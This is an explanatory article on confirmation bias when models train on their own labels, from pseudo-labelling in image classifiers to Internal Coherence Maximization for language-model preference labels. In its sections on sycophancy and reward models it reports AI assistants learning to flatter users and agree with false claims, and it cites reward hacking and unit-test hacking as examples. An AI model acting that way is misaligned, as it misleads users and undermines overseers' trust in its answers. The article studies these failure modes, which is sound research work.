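# Confirmation bias and error entrenchment when language models train on their own labels

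## Training a model on labels it wrote itself

In self-training, a machine learning model learns from labels that it, or an earlier copy of it, produced. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email or "answer A is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. People have traditionally supplied the labels, which is slow and expensive, and having a model label its own data avoids much of that expense. But some of its labels will be wrong, and training on them may lead the model to repeat its mistakes more often and with more confidence. Researchers who work on image classifiers call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define it as overfitting to incorrect labels that the network itself predicted, and say the resulting model tends to resist later change.

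Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, including to the preference judgments that teach a model how an assistant should behave. In some of these methods, the model keeps the labels that agree best with one another. True labels should agree well, but so may false ones if the model makes the same mistake each time. Training on labels chosen this way could therefore entrench flattery, a common false belief or an odd mannerism, making it more frequent, more confident or harder to correct.

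### The self-training loop

Suppose the owner of a mailbox marks 100 messages as spam or not spam and leaves another 10,000 unmarked. A filter learns from the 100 marked messages. Self-training then runs in four steps.

1. Predict. The filter gives every unmarked message a label and a probability.
2. Select. It keeps only the labels above some threshold, say 95 percent.
3. Retrain. A new filter learns from the 100 marked messages and the selected ones together.
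4. Repeat. The new filter goes back over the messages that remain.

*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes the same procedure for classifiers in general. The selected labels are pseudo-labels, which the model predicts and then trains on as if they were true.

The loop can teach the filter patterns that the owner never marked. If the marked spam mentions lotteries, the filter will confidently label other lottery messages as spam, and many of those will also mention wire transfers. After retraining on them, the filter catches wire-transfer messages that don't mention a lottery. Mistakes spread the same way. If a tennis club sends a newsletter about its charity lottery and the filter labels it spam with high confidence, the club's name counts as evidence of spam after retraining. The next newsletter then goes into the spam folder even though it doesn't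 mention a lottery, and becomes another training example that links the club to spam. Only the owner could correct this, because the filter's own labels now repeat the mistake.

The idea dates from the 1960s. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed pattern from a teacher, and a version that uses its own output in place of the teacher. The version without a teacher did not converge to the best possible detector, but Scudder found that it came close in practical cases. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to language. To separate living plants from factories in 7,538 uses of the word "plant", he labelled only the sentences that also contained "life" or "manufacturing", about 2 percent of the total, and let the algorithm extend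 the labels to the rest over repeated rounds of training. He judged the process mostly self-correcting, but warned that some strong cues may "become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". The term "pseudo-label" comes from Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), which trained a neural network on handwritten digits. Lee gave each unlabelled image the class that the network predicted with the highest probability, and recomputed these labels at every update.

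### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. It produces the right answer but has not learned to stop there.

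Developers first train the base model on examples of instructions and good responses. Then they collect preference labels, which are judgments that one of two responses is better. Comparing is easier than composing: as a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains, annotators no longer have to write a perfect response themselves. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

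P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and they repeat the whole pipeline with new preference data each time.

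A fault in the preference labels therefore affects even the model's responses to questions that no annotator saw. The reward model learns whatever pattern the labels follow, and reinforcement learning then pushes every response towards that pattern.

### Why let the model supply the preference labels

One reason to train a model on its own labels is that people label hard tasks badly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, note that models can copy the mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit the flaws in human feedback. In one of their tests, five annotators looked at pairs of blog posts and guessed which post a man had written. Their labels never contradicted one another, yet they were right on only 60 percent of the test pairs, where random guessing would give 50 percent. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account by the same group,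 states that when people cannot judge a future model's output, training on their approval may teach the model to tell them what they want to hear.

A deeper difficulty is that some questions have no answer key. Mathematics benchmarks come with golden labels, reference answers that researchers take as correct when they measure accuracy. There are no such labels for which of two replies a person would prefer after hearing the objections, learning the relevant facts and thinking it over, because nobody has carried out that reflection and recorded the results. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, when they mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. They could check whether a method judged the solutions correctly, but for the political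 claims they could only check whether it signaled doubt by giving a middling score.

Of these two reasons, the one about hard factual tasks supports self-labelling more strongly, because a true answer exists and a model may know it when the annotators do not. A model can also label questions of reflective preference, but nobody can check those labels or tell a confident wrong one from a good one.

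Developers can produce such labels in several ways. They can ask a separate model to act as judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this method scales, but that the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. They can also have a model answer the same question many times and take a majority vote, using the most frequent answer as the label. Internal Coherence Maximization, a consistency-based method from Wen and colleagues, searches for the set of labels that best predict one another according to the model. People still write the task description, for instance that response A is "more helpful and harmless" than response B, but the model's choice of which pairs fit that description in effect determines what the words mean.

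### How a set of labels can be wrong

Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of what a model will learn from faulty labels. The six invented pairs below illustrate this. In each pair, the more accurate answer should win, and the last three columns show the choices of three faulty labellers.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Correct label | Makes scattered mistakes | Sides with the user | Prefers a cheerful remark |
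|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 7 × 8? | 56. | 54. Great question! | A | B | A | B |
| What is the capital of France? | Lyon. | Paris. Enjoy your trip! | B | A | B | B |
| I think 12 × 12 is 124. Right? | Yes, 124. | No, 144. Nice try, though! | B | B | A | B |
| I think 91 is prime. Right? | No, it is 7 × 13. | Yes. Well spotted! | A | A | B | B |
| How many legs does a spider have? | Eight. Fun creatures! | Six. | A | A | A | A |
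| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Venus. Glad you asked! | Mercury. | B | B | B | A |

The scattered labeller gets two of the six wrong, and the errors are unrelated. One is in arithmetic and the other in geography, and the labeller chose a chatty answer in one case and a curt answer in the other. The labeller who sides with the user also gets two wrong, but both errors come from a single rule, which is to choose the answer that agrees with the user whenever the user states an opinion. Such a mistake is a coherent error. The labeller who likes cheerful remarks matches the correct column three times out of six, no better than chance, even though all six labels would be correct if the task were to judge cheerfulness.

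One way to compare the sets is to hide one label and guess it from the other five. Most of the visible scattered labels favour the accurate answer, so the natural guess for the capital of France is Paris. The hidden label is Lyon, so the mistake is easy to spot. In the flattering set, the hidden label can be the one for the user who thinks 12 × 12 is 124. The visible labels favour the accurate answer when the user gives no opinion and the flattering answer in the one other case where the user gives one. The best guess is therefore the flattering answer, which matches the hidden label. The cheerful labels are even easier to guess. A method that selects labels for their agreement with each other can therefore catch scattered mistakes, but not the mistakes in the flattering or cheerful sets.

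The distinction between a coherent error and a different concept depends partly on how the labels are described, since siding with the user is also a concept. The two still differ in what else a reward model learns from the labels. A reward model trained on the flattering set would still favour accurate answers on most questions, while one trained on the cheerful set would learn nothing about accuracy.

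Language models sometimes label examples by the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues built poem pairs in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels matched theirs no more often than chance, since nothing in the ordinary idea of a good poem involves the sun. Researchers call such a concept not salient, meaning that the model does not readily identify it as what the labels are about. Canavan and colleagues found the reverse problem when they tried to sort political statements by factual correctness. Political leaning was more salient to the model than truth, and most of their methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about facts.

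### Sycophancy, misconceptions and persona quirks

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user even when doing so makes the answer less accurate. In an example from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a user thinks that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and asks whether that is right. A sycophantic model says yes, although the correct answer is 6. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), ordinary training can produce sycophancy because a reward model has trouble distinguishing real help from mere agreement. It learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to agree. Human preference labels can thus introduce sycophancy before any self-labelling begins.

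A popular misconception is a false belief that many people hold and repeat, such as the belief that humans use only ten percent of their brains. A model can make this kind of error even when the user expresses no opinion, because the text its base model learned from contains the belief many times. Researchers often test for such errors with TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which a model has to tell true answers from common false ones. Misconceptions are hard to place in the table above. They look scattered because each concerns a different subject, but a single rule, "prefer what most people say", would generate them all.

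A persona quirk is a stable trait of a model's assistant character that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often than before. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of all mentions of goblins. The reward meant to encourage that personality's playful style had also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI describes a loop much like the one in the mailbox, in which the model writes more goblins, some of its outputs become examples for later training, and the model becomes more likely to write them. Investigators found many such examples in the training data of GPT-5.5. A misdirected reward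 started the habit, and OpenAI did not measure how much of the later growth came from the reused outputs.

Researchers disagree about what happens when a model picks its labels for their coherence. Wen and colleagues argue that coherence recovers the intended concept, because a pretrained model already represents truth and helpfulness and training only has to draw them out. The opposing view is that training entrenches any coherent set of labels, even a wrong one. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a small model trained on its own majority votes until its answers to competition problems were nearly unanimous and its accuracy was zero. Africa and Mani, as well as Wilson, Huang and Huang in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), hold that the outcome depends on the structure of the error, with unstable or scattered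 mistakes tending to fade while stable and shared ones may grow.

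## How pseudo-labelling makes early mistakes permanent in classifiers

Both sides of this disagreement agree on how a classifier makes its own mistakes permanent. Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2022 and comes from image classifiers, many of them small networks that started with random weights and a few hundred true labels. Their error rates are now of historical interest, but the mechanism follows from how a network learns from a label, and it applies to any model that trains on its own answers.

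### One wrong label, step by step

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training then lowers a loss, which measures how far the probabilities are from the label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ y_c log(p_c)

Here p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, and y_c is the label's entry for that class. A hard pseudo-label has a 1 for the class that the model currently rates highest and a 0 for every other class, so only one term of the sum remains:

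L = −log(p_top)

The only way to lower this loss is to raise the probability of the class that the model already prefers.

Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, assigns "dog" a probability of 0.60 for a picture of a cat. Let z be the dog logit minus the cat logit. The probability of dog is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so z starts at 0.41. With "dog" as the pseudo-label, a training step of size 1 adds 1 − p to z. The first step adds 0.40 and raises p to 0.69. The second adds 0.31 and raises p to 0.75. After ten steps p is 0.91, although none of the steps used any new information about the picture.

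Training on the true label, "cat", would instead have lowered z by p at each step. One step takes the probability of dog from 0.60 to 0.45, which changes the model's answer to "cat", and a second takes it to 0.34. The true label can still correct the model later, but after ten self-labelled steps it takes three steps instead of one. The mistake becomes permanent because self-training never supplies the true label.

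The push is also strongest when the model is least sure, since 1 − p is largest when p is near 0.5. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan et al., 2024) compares this with training that lowers the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. That method also makes predictions more confident, but it barely changes the uncertain ones. For the cat picture, it would change z by about 0.10 in the first step instead of 0.40. Hard pseudo-labels amplify guesses from the start of training, and the paper calls the resulting early errors "hardly recoverable".

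In a real network, the same weights produce the predictions for every picture, so each step also changes the predictions for pictures that resemble this one. This can spread the mistake, as with the tennis club's newsletters, or remove it if most of the similar pictures have correct labels.

### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

A filter that keeps only labels above a confidence threshold would have excluded the cat picture, at 0.60. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold of 0.95, as does much of the work since, according to *MTSSL* (2026). Sohn and colleagues found that a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, so the filter does some good. But it tests only the model's confidence, so wrong labels still pass when the model is confident in them. A wrong label that falls below the threshold may also pass later, after training on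 similar pictures has raised its probability.

Pseudo-labelling tends to make networks overconfident. Mishra and colleagues trained a network with FixMatch, a pseudo-labelling method from Sohn and colleagues, using 200 true labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network misclassified 31 percent of the test images, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. On another dataset, the highest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 in a network trained only on true labels to nearly 12.5 in one also trained on pseudo-labels.

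Besides applying a confidence threshold, FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image, such as one flipped or shifted, and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, its error was about 5 percent with 250 true labels, against 50 percent for plain pseudo-labelling. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with the light kind, accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then, despite the confidence threshold, fell to 12 percent, close to the 10 percent that random guessing would give.

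### The experiments that established the problem

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, used the term "confirmation bias" for a problem in networks that generate their own training targets. If those targets are weighted too heavily, they wrote, the penalty for contradicting them outweighs the penalty for misclassifying real examples, and the network stops learning anything new. They cite nobody for the term, though others may have used it earlier. Arazo and colleagues, whose definition is now the standard one, cite Tarvainen and Valpola and mention "noise accumulation" as another name for the problem.

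Arazo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a 13-layer network for ten passes on the true labels alone, then used it to label the remaining images and revised those labels after every pass, for 400 passes in total. These were soft labels, which recorded the network's probability for every class instead of a single class. A soft label taken from the current prediction doesn't change that prediction, because the two already match. But the training also penalized predictions that spread probability across classes, and this penalty pushed each prediction towards a single class.

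They tried two changes to this naive version: mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step. They set the minimum at 16. With 500 true labels and batches of 100, a batch would otherwise contain about one. The table gives the percentage of held-out images that the network misclassified.

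| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

With 4,000 true labels, confirmation bias was a modest problem and mixup removed much of it. With 500, naive pseudo-labelling misclassified more than half the images, and neither change was enough alone. Networks trained only on the true labels had error rates of about 44 percent with 500 labels and 19 percent with 4,000. The comparison is rough, because those networks used a different test set and more varied training images, but it suggests that naive pseudo-labelling helped with 4,000 true labels and did harm with 500. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty in its wrong answers rose sharply during training, and that mixup reduced it.

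As true labels become scarcer, the bias can increase abruptly rather than in proportion. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network on "two moons", a standard toy problem in which the network has to separate points that form two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 20, 10 or 5 true labels per crescent, but their accuracy dropped abruptly with 2. The network made most of its corrections in the first 25 of 200 training rounds and fixed few of its remaining mistakes after that.

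To test whether the early rounds matter most, the same researchers supplied better pseudo-labels for five rounds at different points in training. These helped most at the very beginning, which is direct evidence that early mistakes persist, although the experiment only classified points on a plane. An experiment by Sohn and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, fits the pattern. They gave FixMatch one correctly labelled image per class. Median accuracy was 78 percent when the ten images were typical of their classes, but 10 percent, no better than guessing, when they were outliers. Both sets of labels were correct, but the outliers gave the network a poor basis for its first guesses.

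Confidence thresholds offer the least protection when labels are scarce. *When Confidence Fails* (2025), a study of networks that label every pixel of an image, reports that as true labels become fewer, overconfident networks accept more pseudo-labels and the number of false ones rises sharply.

### How the remedies act on the loop

Mixup slows the growth of a network's confidence in a wrong label by blending images and their labels. For example, it might blend 70 percent of a cat picture, wrongly labelled "dog", with 30 percent of a truck picture. The target becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 truck, so training on the blend never pushes the network towards certainty in "dog". But the target still contains no information that the first picture shows a cat.

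Including a minimum number of true labels in every batch gives the network evidence against its mistakes at each training step. With only 500 true labels among tens of thousands of images, almost all of the loss comes from pseudo-labels, so the network can lower it by fitting its own predictions while still misclassifying the labelled images. Showing it the true labels more often makes those errors add more to the loss. This helps only up to a point. When Arazo and colleagues raised the minimum from 16 to 64 per batch, the error with 500 labels rose from 13.68 to 19.40 percent.

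Another approach is to get the pseudo-labels from a different model. Tarvainen and Valpola used a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the weights of the network in training. The teacher is more accurate than the network at any one moment, but the two remain closely related. In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) argue that such a teacher can accumulate the same errors. They instead trained two networks with different random starting weights. Each network labels images for itself and passes its confident labels to the other.

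This works to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic version, Blum and Mitchell's co-training (1998). Co-training splits the data into two views. To classify web pages by topic, for instance, one classifier might use the words on the page and another the links that point to it. Each view must be enough to predict the label, and the original algorithms assume that the views are independent once the true label is known. The link classifier's mistakes then look like random noise to the word classifier, which finds no pattern in them to learn.

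Two networks trained on the same images do not meet this condition. With 40 true labels on CIFAR-10, the full method of Yao and colleagues reached 91.8 percent accuracy, against 88.3 percent for FixMatch. But the method also gave uncertain labels less weight and added labels for what an image does not show. With those two changes alone, accuracy was 90.2 percent, so exchanging labels between the networks added about 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The two networks' pseudo-labels also grew more alike during training, which left each network less able to correct the other.

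Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, used true labels to correct the teacher. A teacher network labels a batch of images, and a student network takes one training step on those labels. The algorithm then measures the student's loss on images with true labels, and adjusts the teacher so that its labels would have made this loss smaller. In symbols, the teacher's weights T should minimise

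L_true(S − η ∇L_pseudo(T, S))

where S stands for the student's weights, η for the size of its training step and ∇L_pseudo for the gradient of its loss on the teacher's labels. The expression in brackets is the student after one lesson, and L_true is its loss on the true labels. If the teacher's labels harm the student, the teacher changes.

Pham and colleagues tested Meta Pseudo Labels on the two moons dataset, using 2,000 points, of which 6 had true labels. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling started from a bad classifier and ended up misclassifying half the points, including some of the 6 labelled ones. Meta Pseudo Labels separated the two classes correctly. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 true labels, it reached 96.1 percent accuracy, compared with 94.9 percent for a network trained on the true labels of all the images. It also set a record of 90.2 percent on ImageNet, a much larger image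 benchmark.

*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), however, reports that such correction does not improve a learner that already adapts its confidence threshold during training, and can make it worse. The correction gave the strongest gains when combined with a better way of selecting which labels to use.

### When self-training corrects mistakes

Self-training often produces a model that is more accurate than the one that wrote its labels, even with no further true labels. Wei and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions. Call two images neighbours if slight alterations can make them nearly identical. Formally, B(x) is the set of points within a small distance r of some altered version of image x, and x and x′ are neighbours if B(x) and B(x′) overlap. For a set of images V, N(V) is the set of all their neighbours, and P_i(V) is the share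 of class i that falls in V. The conditions are these:

- **Expansion.** The data satisfy (a, c)-expansion if, for every class i and every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a, P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}. Let ā be the largest share of any class that has wrong pseudo-labels. The theorem requires ā < 1/3, and (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ > 3.
- **Separation.** The true label changes somewhere within B(x) for at most a small share μ of all images.
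- **Consistency.** Training rewards a classifier for matching the pseudo-labels and penalises it for giving different answers within the same B(x).

Let c be the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā. The classifier that best meets the training objective then satisfies

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 6, for example, the first factor is 0.4. If 10 percent of the pseudo-labels are wrong and μ is 0.1 percent, the new classifier is wrong on at most 4.24 percent of images.

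For a new classifier to correct mistaken pseudo-labels, the mistakes have to be a minority in every class, and every group of them has to border on a much larger group of images from the same class. Images of different classes should rarely be neighbours. If the classifier repeats a group of mistakes, then to be consistent it must also give the wrong answer for the group's neighbours. Most of those neighbours have correct pseudo-labels, so repeating the mistakes contradicts more labels than correcting them would. The best available classifier therefore corrects them.

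By the same argument, a group of similar mistakes can survive if it has few correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose the first model labels every hairless cat a dog, and hairless cats have few neighbours among other cats. A new classifier can repeat the error without contradicting any correct label nearby, and nothing in self-training would correct it. Such an error violates the expansion condition even if it affects very few images, whereas the same number of mistakes scattered among ordinary cats would probably disappear.

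The theorem concerns the best possible solution to the training objective, which real training may not find. Researchers also cannot check expansion directly on a finite set of photographs, because the condition applies to all the images that could occur. Wei and colleagues instead checked it on generated images and found that typical mistakes had correctly classified neighbours. Amini and colleagues describe a related proof for linear classifiers, which also depends on an assumption about the starting point.

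### What carries over to preference labels

Two of the remedies, the minimum number of true labels per batch and Meta Pseudo Labels, need true labels throughout training, so label-free preference training cannot use them. Mixup, heavy distortion, thresholds and a second network don't need true labels, but the image researchers always applied them to classifiers that had learned from some. Their results don't show how well these remedies would work when training starts with no true labels. Training a language model on its own majority votes resembles the classifier loop most closely. Researchers have since tried other remedies on language models.

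Having no true labels also creates a problem that the classifiers did not have. Wei and colleagues prove that, given expansion and separation, an algorithm can sort images into the right classes without labels, but only up to a permutation, meaning it can separate cats from dogs without knowing which group is which. Similarly, reversing every judgment in a set of preference labels leaves them just as consistent with one another. Something outside the labels has to determine which version is right, and in a language model this can only be the task description and what the model learned in pretraining.

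Pretraining also gives a network a better start. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, argue that wrong pseudo-labels easily mislead a network trained from scratch, especially when there are many classes, and that a pretrained network resists them better. Wen, Pizarro and Williams likewise took their first pseudo-labels from features that a network had learned without labels, and improved accuracy by an average of 7 percent across four image benchmarks. A language model has a much larger advantage, because it has learned a great deal about arithmetic, geography and what people find helpful before it labels its first pair of replies. Its early labels may therefore be accurate enough for correct answers to outnumber mistakes, as the theorem requires.

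But a pretrained network can still reinforce its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues adapted a pretrained network to recognise 200 species of birds, using true labels for 15 percent of the training images. Adding FixMatch to the adaptation method lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 46.8 percent. On photographs of cars, the same combination lowered accuracy with 15 percent of the labels and raised it with 30 percent. The overconfident networks that Mishra and colleagues tested were also pretrained.

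Pretraining can also cause errors in a language model. The image classifiers made their early mistakes because they were trained on too few examples, and many of those mistakes depended on which images happened to be labelled. A language model trained on text that repeats a popular misconception thousands of times starts with a wrong answer, which it may give confidently and in many different wordings. The neighbours of that answer, in the theorem's sense, are then likely to be wrong too.

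## The case for trusting labels that agree with one another

The best reason to trust a language model's labels is its pretraining, which also gives it popular misconceptions. Wen and colleagues reason that if a single concept produced every label in a set, a model that learned this concept in pretraining can predict each label from the others. Labels that mix several concepts, or follow none, are harder to predict. So a search for the most predictable labels should find ones that follow a concept the model already has, and the task description steers the search towards the intended concept.

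### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, gives each possible set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each example x_i, the algorithm hides the label y_i, shows the base model all the other examples with their labels, and takes the log of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logs. It is zero if the model predicts every label with certainty, and falls further below zero the worse the model predicts. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was slow.

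People write the rules for what counts as a contradiction, and the rules are simple. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ. In a comparison, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements, each of which the model has to label true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
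2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table scores four ways of labelling them. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each one applies to all four labels in its row.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | Contradictions | Score with α = 50 |
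|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | 0 | −183 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The labels in the third row score worst because preferring both honesty and cheating on tests fits no ordinary idea of harmlessness. The second row, which reverses every label in the first, scores lower than the first only because the model learned in pretraining roughly what "harmless" means.

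The last row has the best score although some of its labels contradict one another. The model can easily predict the next label in a run of identical ones, and the penalty of 4 (the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs in both orders) is small next to a weight of 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly.

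With 2,000 examples there are 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM searches among them as follows:

1. **Start.** Give random labels to about eight examples and repair any contradictions.
2. **Choose an example.** It may be unlabelled or already labelled, so the search can return to earlier decisions. Unlabelled examples that could contradict an existing label get priority.
3. **Label it.** Show the base model the other labelled examples and take the label it finds most probable.
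4. **Repair.** If two labels contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. **Accept or reject.** Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by an amount d, keep the set anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

The last step comes from a search technique called simulated annealing. T is the "temperature", which starts at 10 and falls during the search. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9, and the label doesn't affect the other predictions. Adding it lowers the score by 50 × 0.105, or about 5.3. The search accepts such a label 59 percent of the time at the first step, but only about 5 percent of the time at the hundredth. By then, a new label usually has to make the others easier to predict to be accepted.

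Unlike ordinary pseudo-labelling, ICM repairs contradictions between labels before it compares scores, so a correct new label can overturn older, wrong labels instead of being rejected for contradicting them.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on GSM8K, where the model judges whether solutions to school math problems are correct, and on Alpaca, where it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. They also tested it on the blog posts for which five annotators had guessed the author's gender with 60 percent accuracy. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.1 models that learned from different labels.

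| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 |

The ICM labels nearly matched golden labels on mathematics and gender, as they did on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, they beat the human labels by 2.5 points. But each human training label there came from a single annotator, while the test answers were majority votes among four. The result therefore shows that ICM can beat labels from single annotators, but it doesn't show that ICM can beat the best judgment people could give.

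ICM also did much better than CCS, a 2022 method that uses only logical consistency to look for truth in a model's internal activations. CCS reached 67 percent on GSM8K and 53 percent on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's advantage to mutual predictability, since many irrelevant features can also satisfy simple logical rules.

The researchers then used ICM labels to train whole assistants. In the June 2025 version of the paper, a reward model trained on these labels guided the reinforcement learning of an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another reward model rated its answers above those of a human-supervised counterpart in 60 percent of comparisons. The January 2026 revision reports the experiment with the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, where the two assistants scored about the same on average. The assistant trained with ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics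 and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they would not reveal a fault that this model shared with the assistant, such as a bias toward flattery.

The reward model results are less encouraging about scaling to stronger models. With 5,000 preference pairs, ICM labels produced a slightly better reward model than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a worse one on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, where most of the reward models were close to guessing, the Sonnet model trained on human labels was right 66 percent of the time. Human labels therefore helped the stronger model more than ICM labels did, at least where it had room to improve. Wen and colleagues still expect self-labelling to work better than human labelling once models are broadly superhuman.

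*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four base models. ICM's labels agreed with at least 81 percent of the reference judgments in Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral opinions. ICM did worst at comparing how pleasant two outcomes are, where the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 52 to 60 percent. Crowdworkers supplied much of the reference data, so a moral error that most of them shared would count as a correct answer. *ConsistRM* (2026) takes a similar approach to reward models that write critiques. It trains them without human labels to agree with their earlier verdicts and to give consistent critiques.

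Wen and colleagues still propose a role for people, because ICM gives limited control over what the model learns. They suggest that people write a constitution (a list of principles for the assistant) and use ICM to label which replies follow each principle. People would then check whether the model applied the principles as intended.

### Whether bad early labels trap the search

In image classifiers, mistakes made early in training tended to last. To see whether ICM has the same weakness, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong in a test on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell only moderately. ICM's search can revise any label, so a few wrong ones at the start do not last long.

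Labelling every example before the search began did more harm. Wen and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, using either random labels or the model's own zero-shot answers, which it gives without seeing any labelled examples. The search then often got stuck with a poor set of labels. The zero-shot case is the closest to confirmation bias. The search probably gets stuck there because thousands of labels from one model support one another, so changing any single label lowers the score even when the change is correct. If so, the number of early mistakes and their agreement with one another matter more than whether the first few labels are right.

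This matters in practice because ICM for large datasets starts from the model's own labels. The standard algorithm has to fit all the labelled examples into one prompt, which is impossible when a single example can take up thousands of tokens. The large-scale version labels everything zero-shot, divides the data into parts, and relabels each part with a model trained on the others. Relabelling can remove mistakes found in only one part, but a mistake that follows the same rule in every part will probably survive. This version also resolves contradictions differently, by keeping the label in which the model is most confident and changing the others to match. A confident mistake can therefore spread to related examples, just as it can get past a classifier's confidence threshold.

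The simple rules against contradiction also matter. Without them, the search on Alpaca almost always ended by giving every comparison the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. This collapse was rare on TruthfulQA. Even supporters of ICM therefore have an example of coherence producing useless labels, which they prevent with rules that people supply.

### Why coherent labels beat equally accurate random ones

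Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model learns equally well from any labels that are mostly right. They built a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the mistakes placed at random. When they gave each set to Llama models as examples in a prompt, the ICM labels always led to substantially higher test accuracy.

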